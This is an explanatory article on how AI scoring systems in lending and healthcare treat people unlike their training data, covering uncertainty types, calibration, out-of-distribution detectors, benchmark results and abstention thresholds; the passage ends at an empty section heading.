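# How an AI evaluator should treat a person unlike anyone in its training data

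## People a model's training data does not describe

Banks, employers, hospitals and welfare agencies use AI systems, here called evaluators, to score people, rank them or recommend decisions about them. An evaluator's developer typically fits a model to records of past applicants and their outcomes, then applies it to each new applicant. The model's training distribution is the population and the kinds of record that those examples came from. A record from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the person it describes is an unfamiliar person for that evaluator. A model could decline to answer in such cases, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on models that can decline back to 1970.

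A nurse who immigrated eight months ago has steady pay from a hospital but no domestic credit file. She applies for a loan, and the lender runs a model trained on borrowers with at least two years of domestic credit history.

In the United States her position would be a common one. The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, uses the term "credit invisible" for adults with no credit record, and counts separately those whose record is too thin or too old to score. Its corrected figures for December 2020, which AFSA's *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025) sets out, are 7.0 million and 25.4 million adults. A blank file is also poor evidence of a bad risk. Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins (2025), in *Immigration and Credit in America*, followed immigrants through a 10 percent sample of American credit records from 2000 to 2024. Immigrants started with a blank report whatever they had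 borrowed and repaid abroad, yet on entering the credit market they scored 20 to 35 points above non-immigrants on average. (The comparison leaves out people who never got into the credit system, so it cannot show how they would have repaid.)

### How the model scores her anyway

The lender's model will return a normal-looking score for the nurse. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a standard machine learning model always makes a prediction, even for an input very different from its training examples.

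A common choice for loan files is a boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sends a record left or right at a series of questions, such as whether the oldest account is more than five years old. If a field is blank for a new applicant but was never blank in training, scikit-learn's widely used *HistGradientBoostingClassifier* sends the record down the branch with the most training samples, according to its documentation. *Missing Values (Categorical/Factors)* describes the same rule in a second software library. At every question about credit history, the nurse's record therefore follows the branch taken by most of the borrowers who reached that question, so her score combines her real salary with other people's credit history.

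If the lender's software writes a zero for "months of credit history" instead of leaving the field blank, the model groups the nurse with the borrowers who have the shortest histories. No borrower in the training data had fewer than 24 months, so no tree splits between zero and 24. The two conventions can give her quite different scores, and neither score is based on data from people like her. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) found something close to the second case in real data. Recent immigrants had somewhat lower scores than their repayment justified, apparently because their short files resembled those of young borrowers, who repay less well.

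Neural networks behave differently, and the evidence on how is mixed. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high-confidence predictions once the input is far enough from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found more cautious behavior across eight datasets of images and text. Predictions tended to drift toward a constant as inputs grew less like the training data, and this constant was often close to the best single guess a model could make without any input. The signal from an unfamiliar input shrank as it passed through the layers, until the network's fixed terms dominated the output. Exceptions included inputs designed to fool the network.

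Neither result gives a lender much reassurance. If 95 percent of past borrowers repaid, the best guess without any input is a 95 percent chance of repayment, which looks to a loan officer like a confident approval. Kang and colleagues also did not test loan records, so it is unclear how far the drift toward the average would carry over to them.

### Four ways to become an exception

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) argues that people have a right to be considered as possible exceptions. It describes four ways a model can fail a person, and having too few similar people in the training data is only one of them. Only some of the four leave a trace in the person's record, so a check that looks only at records cannot find the others.

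The training data may contain too few cases similar to the person's, as in Cen and Raghavan's example of a medical condition that appears once in a dataset drawn from the general population. Training minimizes average error, which one patient barely affects. If the record includes the fields that make the person rare, someone can usually detect this problem by counting the similar cases, of which the nurse has none.

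A model can be too simple to represent some people accurately. For example, a hospital model might add a fixed amount of risk for each year of age, when the true risk is high for newborns, low for young adults and high again for the old. The model will be wrong about newborns even if thousands of them are in the data, because a straight line cannot follow that curve. Nothing in a newborn's record looks unusual, so the error shows up only when someone compares predictions with outcomes. Hendrickx and colleagues note that more data will not fix it.

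A model built on American criminal justice data would probably do badly in Britain, because the population is different. Comparing British defendants' records with the training data will reveal this if the recorded values differ, but not if the values look the same and mean something else. For example, two prior convictions could indicate a different history of offending under British charging practices.

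Sometimes the record has no field for a relevant fact about a person. Cen and Raghavan describe a computer science department that admits graduate students purely on undergraduate major and grades, and so misses applicants with other majors who have since gained relevant work experience. Because the record contains nothing about that experience, such an applicant looks identical on paper to a weaker one.

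In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) found people of this last kind by interviewing 40 families from a long-running American study of children. Hundreds of researchers had already used the study's data to build models to predict how the children would turn out. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.04 for a girl called Lola in the paper, but she reported 3.75. Her mother had been involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school, and her grandparents supplied health insurance and an address in a better school's area. The survey had not measured this support.

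The nurse is an exception in two ways. Her credit file is conspicuously blank, and it has no field for any loans she repaid in her home country. A colleague who immigrated three years ago and opened a credit card on arrival has a short but complete domestic file, which looks like that of a much younger borrower. It also omits the loans she repaid over ten years abroad, but nothing in it suggests that they are missing.

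### Unfamiliar people and unpredictable people

A person unlike anyone in the training data can still be easy to predict. An applicant who wants to borrow a small sum while holding a hundred times that amount in savings may resemble no past borrower, but is still very likely to repay. People who do resemble the training data can also be hard to predict. The models in Lola's study had 12,942 survey answers to draw on and 2,121 children to learn from, and their developers tested them on other children from the same study. The best model reached an R² of 0.19 for grades, where 0 means doing no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction. A check for unusual records would not have flagged a boy called Charles, yet the model predicted 3.15 for his grades and he reported 1.75. He was attending an online school, and that semester he had moved from the dining room to the basement,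 where he often played video games.

The literature on models that can decline to answer makes the same division. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), for example, distinguishes novelty rejection, for inputs from regions with little or no training data, from ambiguity rejection, for inputs whose correct label is unclear.

Behind this lies a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may put both at fifty-fifty, but a dictionary settles only the question about the word. Lundberg and colleagues use a closely related split, which is exact when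 error is measured in squares:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

Here X is the record, Y the outcome and f(X) the model's prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people with identical records. The second is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. Charles's basement semester contributes to irreducible error. The nurse's problem is mostly learning error, because the lender has never observed the average outcome for people like her.

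A single probability does not show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known are both assigned a one-half probability of heads. Likewise, a lender might give an applicant a 50 percent chance of repayment because half of a large, well-studied group of similar borrowers defaults, or because it knows nothing about borrowers like the applicant.

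Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, though textbooks often define this uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. All the training examples come from group A, where outcomes are coin flips. In group B one hidden fact determines the outcome, and group A's outcomes carry no information about it. The uncertainty about group B stays at exactly one bit however many records from group A are added, but a single outcome from group B removes it. If group B's outcomes match the hidden fact only nine times in ten, Young's upper bound on the remaining epistemic uncertainty is multiplied by 0.6 with each new observation from group B, while observations from group A still don't reduce the uncertainty. Real lending is less extreme, because borrowers with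 credit files presumably reveal something about borrowers without them. Still, a few hundred repayment outcomes from recent immigrants would probably help the nurse more than a million from people with long files.

Another remedy is to add fields to the record. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that this raises epistemic uncertainty, because a richer description takes more data to learn from. A field for foreign credit history would separate immigrants whose records now look alike, but at first the lender would have no past cases showing what the field predicts.

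The two kinds are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that popular definitions contradict each other. If only two explanations of the data remain and they predict opposite outcomes, one school of thought puts epistemic uncertainty at its maximum and another puts it close to zero. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds were strongly correlated (rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999). The distinction is therefore more useful for choosing a remedy than for reporting two separate numbers beside a score.

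### Confidence and calibration

An evaluator usually supplies a confidence score, a number the model attaches to its own answer, such as its top predicted probability. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence for a yes-or-no prediction as ½ log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted outcome. This is zero when p is 0.5 and about 1.1 when p is 0.9. The formula only rescales p, so if p is wrong for the nurse, her confidence score is wrong too.

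A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives each of a thousand applicants a 90 percent chance of repaying, about 900 of them repay. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) observes that neural networks are often overconfident even on familiar data.

Good calibration overall is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated for a small group. Suppose a lender's model gives 10,000 applicants a 90 percent chance of repaying, 50 of them are recent immigrants, and exactly 90 percent of the others repay. The overall repayment rate would be 89.55 percent if none of the 50 repaid and 90.05 percent if all of them did, so the model would pass the lender's calibration check either way. The Federal Reserve's study found that recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted, even though higher scores went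 with fewer serious delinquencies in every group it examined.

### Trained models and prompted language models

So far the evaluator has been a model trained on past cases. The lender can search those cases for borrowers with no credit file and see that there are none. But a lender might instead give the nurse's application to a general-purpose language model and ask it to judge whether she is a good risk. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text and mostly do not disclose what is in it, so the lender cannot search it for borrowers like her.

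Even a full inventory of the training data might reveal little about whether the model can judge her application. The data could include thousands of passages about immigrant nurses and thin credit files but no record of whether an applicant like her repaid a loan. The model would then have been trained on plenty of text that resembles her file, but without the evidence needed to judge her.

Language models have one clear advantage over most data-driven rules, which, Cen and Raghavan observe, have fixed inputs and cannot take in a kind of fact that was absent from training. A prompt can include new kinds of evidence, such as a letter from the nurse's bank abroad. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division of uncertainty into reducible and irreducible breaks down when a system can hold a conversation, because it can ask for missing information, and the reply may remove uncertainty that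 looked irreducible. But the conversation cannot supply data on how well people with such letters repay their loans.

### Four responses

Instead of giving only a score, an evaluator can abstain, flag, ask or defer. Abstaining means giving no score or recommendation. Flagging means giving the score with a warning that it may be unreliable for this person. Asking means requesting more evidence before giving a score. Deferring means passing the decision to a human reviewer.

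These are often combined in practice. Sargeant and colleagues study "selective abstention", in which the system withholds a low-confidence prediction and a human decides without it, so the system abstains and defers at once. Their alternative, "selective friction", combines a flag with human review by showing the human the prediction along with its low confidence. The lender could withhold the nurse's score, ask for her payslips and a credit report from her home country, and send the whole file to a loan officer. Asking for more information might help her a great deal, but it would not have helped Charles, because the data used to predict his grades stopped at age nine, years before he moved to the basement.

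## Detecting that a record is unlike the training data

Before an evaluator can abstain, flag, ask or defer, its software has to detect that a person's record is unusual. Simple rules can do part of this, such as a check for blank fields. For the rest, researchers have developed dozens of out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, which are meant to be higher for records unlike the training data than for familiar ones. In tests on hospital patients, the best scores detect records from a different source almost perfectly, but most scores do little better than chance at detecting patients from an age group or ethnic group that was missing from the training data.

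### Simple checks

A developer can record, for each field in the training data, whether it was ever blank and what its lowest and highest values were. The software then compares every new record with these notes. The nurse's blank credit fields fail the check for blanks. If the lender's software records her credit history as zero months, that value fails the range check instead.

These checks have to run on the raw record, because many systems fill a blank number with the training average before the model runs. A nurse with no credit history would then be recorded as having an average one and would pass both checks.

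A developer can also reuse the rules that decided who went into the training data. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, note that medical datasets come with inclusion and exclusion criteria, and suggest testing OOD detectors on patients whom those criteria exclude. A lender can apply its own criterion, two years of domestic credit history, directly to applicants. The nurse does not meet it, so the lender can tell without statistics that she is unlike the people in its training data.

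Values that are ordinary separately can be unusual together. Many borrowers in the training data may be 60, and many may have a two-year credit history, but perhaps no 60-year-old has a two-year history. Checking for every new combination is impractical. Thirty yes-or-no fields allow more than a billion combinations, so a large share of ordinary applicants would have one that is not in the training data. A developer can instead check a few pairs of fields chosen in advance, or use a score that measures how unusual a combination is.

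### Five OOD scores

According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors assign a record x a single score o(x) and flag the record if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random OOD record scores higher than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score OOD records as more normal than familiar ones.

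The simplest score uses the model's top predicted probability:

o(x) = 1 − max_c p(y = c | x)

Here p(y = c | x) is the probability that the model assigns to outcome c. The score can flag a strange record only if the model spreads its probability more evenly over the outcomes for that record. If the lender's model gives the nurse a 95 percent chance of repaying, her score is 0.05, the same as for any well-documented borrower with that prediction. Entropy, another common measure of a model's uncertainty, does not help, because with only two outcomes it ranks applicants in the same order.

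A developer can instead train several models for the same task and measure how much they disagree. If K models give repayment probabilities p₁ to p_K, with average p̄, one measure of disagreement is their standard deviation:

σ = √[ (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)² ]

Another is the mutual information, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p (1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1):

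I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

Suppose one model gives an applicant a 10 percent chance of repaying and another gives 90 percent. The average prediction, 50 percent, has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The mutual information, I, is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both models had given 50 percent, the average would still be 50 percent, but I would be zero because the two predictions would be the same. Mutual information is therefore meant to capture only epistemic uncertainty.

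The models in such an ensemble could easily make similar predictions about the nurse. If they are boosted trees fitted to the same borrowers, they will probably all treat her missing credit history in much the same way. Their agreement would come from a gap in their shared data.

Distance scores ignore the prediction and compare the record with the training records. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record is from the average record of the nearest outcome class, taking into account how much each field varies and how the fields are correlated:

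o(x) = min_c (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average record in class c and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances and correlations. With a neural network, developers usually replace x with the network's internal representation of the record. Suppose that in one class, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.9. A borrower who is two standard deviations above average on both has a squared distance of 4.2, while one who is two above average in age and two below in length of credit history has a squared distance of 80.

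The score could therefore flag the nurse if she is 50 and the software records her history as zero, but if she is 24, a zero puts her close to many young borrowers. If the software fills in the average instead, her record no longer shows the most unusual thing about her. Adding a yes-or-no field for "no credit file" does not fix this, because every past borrower has the same value in it, so its variance is zero and Σ has no inverse.

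Nearest-neighbor distance drops the assumption that each class clusters around one center. It averages the distance from x to the k closest training records, where k is a small number such as 10:

o(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − x_i‖, summed over the k nearest records x_i

The nurse's nearest neighbors would probably be young borrowers with files just over two years old. Their distance from her depends on how many fields there are and how the developer scaled them. If five fields out of fifty concern credit history, the other forty-five can make her look fairly ordinary.

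The last family estimates how common a record is. A density model assigns each record a probability density p(x), and the score is −log p(x). An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the record to a few numbers, h(x), and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Its score is the reconstruction error:

o(x) = ‖x − g(h(x))‖²

where g is the rebuilding step. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, explain the intuition that an autoencoder learns to rebuild only the kind of data it was trained on. For someone of the nurse's age and salary, an autoencoder fitted to established borrowers might rebuild a credit history of several years, and the gap between that and a recorded zero would raise her score.

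Reconstruction error also shows which fields were hard to rebuild, so a loan officer could see, for example, that the credit history caused the alarm. Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend checking that the fields behind an alarm make sense to experts. They also warn that density models can wrongly flag people from a rare outcome class. At a lender where few borrowers default, a density model might flag an applicant who closely resembles past defaulters as unfamiliar, even though the lender has direct evidence about such people.

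### Tests on intensive-care patients

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran an early large test of these scores on records of people. They used two American datasets of intensive-care stays, MIMIC-III (21,139 stays from a Boston hospital) and eICU (38,072 from many hospitals). The task was to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether a patient would die in hospital. They turned 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, into 588 fields and filled missing values with averages.

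They compared eight predictive models, ranging from logistic regression to three kinds of neural network ensemble, with two models that only learn what typical records look like. These two were an autoencoder, which compressed the 588 fields to 15 numbers, and probabilistic PCA, a simple density model. Most of the predictive models predicted deaths well, giving a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived about 85 percent of the time.

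In the main experiment, Ulmer and colleagues removed a group of patients from the training data, trained the models, and then checked whether the removed patients received higher OOD scores. The groups included women, men, white patients, Black patients, emergency admissions, planned admissions and patients with diagnoses such as epilepsy or kidney failure. They also tested newborns, whom they could find only in the Boston data.

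The models detected only the newborns, although the autoencoder and the density model failed less badly than the other methods on the remaining groups. Newborns differed significantly from the other patients on 70 percent of the fields, but planned admissions in the Boston data differed on 64 percent and still went undetected. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the members of such groups are scattered among the other patients. A group's averages can differ from everyone else's even when each member has close matches in the training data.

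Some of these misses mattered much more than others. Most models trained without planned admissions still ranked those patients' risk of death very well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88, so failing to flag them would have done little harm. Most models trained without emergency admissions had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.75 on emergency patients, and their uncertainty scores were barely better than guessing at identifying these patients, so a hospital would have received worse predictions with no warning.

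In the second experiment, Ulmer and colleagues corrupted the data by multiplying one randomly chosen field by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set, and repeated this for 100 different fields. A useful score should rise as the values become absurd. For most of the predictive models, the AUROC instead fell far below 0.5, meaning the models were more confident about the corrupted records than about the real ones. The autoencoder and the density model did not have this problem, nor did two of the predictive models, though one of those two predicted deaths poorly, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.61.

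Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become confident far from their training data. A classifier divides the space of possible records into regions, many of which extend without limit. Ulmer and colleagues point out that averaging several classifiers widens the uncertain strip between regions, but the averaged prediction is still confident in most of the space far from the training data.

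Finally, they treated each dataset as OOD for models trained on the other. The autoencoder and the density model did best, and a plot showed that the two datasets barely overlap. Yet most models still predicted death well on the other dataset, with an AUROC of about 0.87, so a perfect OOD detector would have flagged thousands of patients for whom the model worked.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the exercise with newer methods. They tested seven density-based detectors and 17 that work on top of a predictive model, each of the 17 on three types of neural network. The data came from 54,826 patients in a newer version of eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The table gives the AUROC of some of these detectors. ResNet and the transformer are two of the three network types.

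| Detector | Other dataset (trained on eICU) | Other dataset (trained on MIMIC-IV) | Non-white patients (trained on white patients, eICU) | Younger patients (trained on over-70s, eICU) | Younger patients (trained on over-70s, MIMIC-IV) | Other care units (trained on one unit, MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.794 |
| Normalizing flow (density model) | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.611 | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.318 |
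| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.584 | 0.516 | 0.554 | 0.740 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance, ResNet | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.543 | 0.577 |
| Top predicted probability, ResNet | 0.636 | 0.195 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.539 | 0.650 |
| Top predicted probability, transformer | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.534 | 0.776 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar records looks almost solved when the records come from a different source, but remains open for groups close to the training data. No detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.57 on either age split. The transformer was less overconfident than the other networks. When the researchers multiplied a random eICU field by 1,000, using the top predicted probability to detect the altered records gave an AUROC of 0.168 with the ResNet and 0.713 with the transformer. In a small artificial example, however,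 the transformer's confidence grew in some directions away from the data.

A detector's good result in one setting is also weak evidence that it will work in another. Zadorozhny and colleagues tested six density-based detectors on intensive-care data from Amsterdam. The best was a normalizing flow, which detected COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 0.9. The same kind of model has the worst result in the table's last column, at 0.318.

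We can learn little from either benchmark about people with missing data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues excluded patients with missing values in the fields they used, and Ulmer and colleagues filled in the missing values. Neither study tested whether a detector could use a gap like the nurse's blank credit file, which is the clearest sign that she is unlike the training data.

### Harmless newcomers

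Many of the newest results concern tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. A lender then supplies its past cases as labeled examples, called the context, and the model predicts outcomes for new rows without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of these models on three datasets, including one on home-equity credit. The models generally predicted outcomes somewhat less well when the new cases came from a different distribution, with AUROC gaps of 0.003 to 0.060. Models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, but none was especially resistant to the shift.

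Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied whether detectors for these models confuse a new person with a new kind of case. Their running example is a marketplace that sorts listings into product categories. A new seller offering a familiar type of product is harmless, so the detector should let the listing through. It should flag a listing whose category is missing from the context, because the model cannot give the right answer.

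Researchers often test detectors by splitting a table at random, which hides this problem because rows from the same seller end up in both the context and the test set. On six tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the familiar test rows from known entities (sellers, users and the like) with rows from new ones. The AUROC of all eight detectors fell, by between 0.05 and 0.16. The random splits had made every detector look better than it would be in use, and had changed which one looked best.

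On one table, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar entities, 0.51 for new entities whose class was in the context, and 0.76 for entities whose class was not. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore flag new entities from known classes before those from the unknown class. Distance did much better on this table, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.18 for confidence. But distance also tends to flag new entities from known classes, and on other tables confidence added useful information.

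The remedy is to create artificial newcomers from the existing data. Wu and colleagues' method, CCD, divides the context into up to five parts, keeping each entity's rows together. It then scores the rows in one part using only the other parts. Those rows come from entities the model has no examples of, but their classes are known and familiar. Repeating this for each part gives a distribution of scores for harmless newcomers.

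CCD then judges a new record against that distribution. A confidence of 0.51 looks alarming when the familiar median is 0.98, but is perfectly ordinary if held-out newcomers typically get 0.51 too. The method makes this comparison for three distances and for the model's confidence, and combines the results:

s(x) = (v + a·u) / (1 + a)

Here v is the combined distance score and u is the confidence score. Distances that systematically rank newcomers above or below familiar rows get less weight within v. The weight a is the share of held-out rows for which the model's top probability was above 0.9. If the model is never that confident about newcomers, a is zero and the score depends only on distance.

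Wu and colleagues tested CCD on NEO-Tab, a set of 14 tables in which every test row comes from a new entity. CCD had an average AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.566 for top predicted probability. The best earlier detector reached 0.749, but the difference from CCD was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On its worst table, CCD scored 0.488, no better than chance.

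A lender could copy the idea by holding out all borrowers from one region or employer at a time, and auditors can use held-out groups similarly. This would show how an ordinary newcomer scores but not how the nurse should score, because the method relies on new groups resembling the held-out ones, and no group of past borrowers lacks a credit file.

The tables also differ from lending because each has at least three classes, and the unknown cases belong to a class that the model cannot output. A loan has only two outcomes, repayment and default. The lender needs to know whether the relationship between record and repayment among past borrowers also holds for the nurse, which NEO-Tab does not measure.

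### The wrong-question objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that confidence and distance scores don't directly measure what a detector should estimate, which is whether a record comes from a different distribution than the training data. Confidence scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label to assign, and distance scores measure whether its internal representation of the record is unusual. For example, a classifier that separates cats from dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes the two animals.

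The argument against using distance to detect unfamiliar records is that training preserves only the information that helps with the task. Li and colleagues trained an image model to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The model's representations of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. No scoring rule can separate two groups whose representations are the same. Similarly, a network trained to predict repayment may discard whatever distinguishes an immigrant's short credit file from a young borrower's.

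Ensembles have a different weakness. As familiar data grows, their members converge on the same answers for everyone, including people the data do not cover. More data on established borrowers could therefore reduce the members' disagreement about the nurse.

Density models measure p(x), how common a record is among familiar people. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being OOD also depends on how common the record is among unfamiliar people:

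p(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x)

A more accurate model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a bell curve centered on 0 and OOD data from one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for the familiar data is the same at −1 and +1, although +1 is much more likely to be OOD, and its AUROC works out to about 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the center of the familiar data far to the left gets 0.92, because it ranks larger values as more likely to be OOD.

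They also tested several popular fixes. Combining distance with confidence helped only in some cases. Training a model to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection on most of their tests, but cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar classes whose images looked different. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs it later had to reject. For example, a model trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else" examples, rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters or mice.

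Defenders of OOD detection could reply that Li and colleagues' experiments use images and text, and mainly target detectors built on a model trained for another task. A rule that checks the raw record for a credit file does not depend on what the model's training preserved. Neither do distances computed on the raw fields, though irrelevant fields can still outweigh the important ones.

Their criticism of ensembles may apply more to existing ensembles than to epistemic uncertainty itself. In Young's example, data from one group left the true uncertainty about the other unchanged. A method that represented this correctly would stay uncertain about the nurse. Such a method is hard to build because an ensemble's members usually share the same assumptions about how to extend their predictions to new people.

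Some poor results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose supposedly unknown examples included a class from the training data. Fixing this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its findings as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument.

In practice, a lender only needs to detect differences that make predictions worse. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes CALD, a monitor designed to do this. It briefly retrains the last part of a tabular foundation model to contradict its original predictions on a batch of new records while staying correct on a set of familiar records with known outcomes. If the model can do both, the new records probably differ in a way that makes its predictions worse, and the monitor raises an alarm.

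On Nguyen and colleagues' credit default dataset, accuracy fell by only 2.8 percentage points on the shifted data, which they count as harmless. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distances raised a false alarm every time. CALD raised no alarm 76 percent of the time with one foundation model, but raised a false alarm every time with another. They also show that no monitor of this type can track harm perfectly, because harm depends on where the model makes mistakes and the monitor has no outcomes for the new records.

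A lender could use CALD to detect that this month's applicants are different in a way that matters. But in these tests CALD judged batches of 128 records, so the lender could not use it to learn anything about the nurse individually.

The strongest reply may be to give up on a universal detector. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites proofs that nobody can learn to detect OOD data in general without assumptions about how it relates to the familiar data. A lender can make such assumptions by listing the unfamiliar groups most likely to apply, such as recent immigrants, and building a check for each. The experiment with cups and skyscrapers suggests that these checks would work for the listed groups and people who resemble them, but not for an applicant who is unusual in a way nobody anticipated.

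### Most flags are false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar people are rare. Suppose 200 of a lender's 10,000 applicants are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. It flags 160 unfamiliar applicants and 980 familiar ones, so only 14 percent of the people it flags are unfamiliar. It also misses the other 40 unfamiliar applicants.

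In general, if a fraction π of applicants are unfamiliar, and the detector flags a fraction t of them and a fraction f of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is:

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise the share of flags that are correct from 14 to 62 percent, if the detector still caught as many unfamiliar people. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms, but it usually means catching fewer unfamiliar people. The share is also higher when more applicants are unfamiliar. If a fifth of a lender's applicants were unfamiliar, 67 percent of the original detector's flags would be correct.

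These numbers assume a better detector than the evidence on people supports. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar applicants follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80 percent of unfamiliar applicants with 10 percent false alarms requires an AUROC of about 0.93. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.584 on the ethnicity split in the table above. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.584 would catch only about 33 of the 200 unfamiliar applicants and still flag 980 familiar ones. About 3 percent of its flags would be correct, compared with 2 percent if applicants were picked at random.

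A check for a missing credit file does not have this problem. Every borrower in the training data had a file, so anyone the check flags is unlike them, unless the credit bureau lookup failed. The check catches the nurse but misses her colleague who immigrated three years ago, whose short but complete file would probably get past the five scores as well.

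## Setting a confidence threshold for abstaining

An evaluator can use a confidence score or an out-of-distribution (OOD) score to decide when to abstain only after someone picks a threshold. Selective prediction means answering the cases that pass the threshold and abstaining on the rest. This usually makes the remaining answers more accurate for people like those in the training data, but often doesn't for unfamiliar people, and the problem can be easy to miss in the average error rate.

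A selective predictor combines a model h, a score g and a threshold τ. It gives the answer h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. Two numbers describe how it performs:

coverage = P( g(X) ≥ τ )

selective risk = P( h(X) ≠ Y | g(X) ≥ τ )

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the lender's model gives answers for 900 of 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 45 of those 900, its coverage is 90 percent and its selective risk is 5 percent. Raising the threshold τ lowers coverage, and the lender hopes it also lowers selective risk.

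### Chow's rule

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces the literature on abstaining to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition. Chow's rule derives the threshold from the penalties for each outcome. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.2 for abstaining and 0 for a correct answer. If the model's top probability is p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p. This is no higher than the penalty for abstaining when 1 − p ≤ 0.2, or p ≥ 0.8.

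More generally, if the penalty for abstaining is d, the threshold is 1 − d. With two possible outcomes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the model should always answer if the penalty is 0.5 or more.

In lending, the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a default costs the lender 1, turning away a good borrower costs 0.25, and abstaining costs 0.1. If p is now the probability of repayment, approving costs 1 − p on average and rejecting costs 0.25p. The lender should approve when p is at least 0.9, reject when p is at most 0.4, and abstain in between. These are only the lender's costs. If abstaining means the nurse gets no loan, she may lose much more than the lender does.

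Chow's rule minimizes expected cost if p is the true probability for the person being evaluated. If the lender's model estimates a 95 percent chance that the nurse will repay, a lender following the rule approves her loan, even though the estimate is based on other people's credit histories.

### Setting the threshold on past cases

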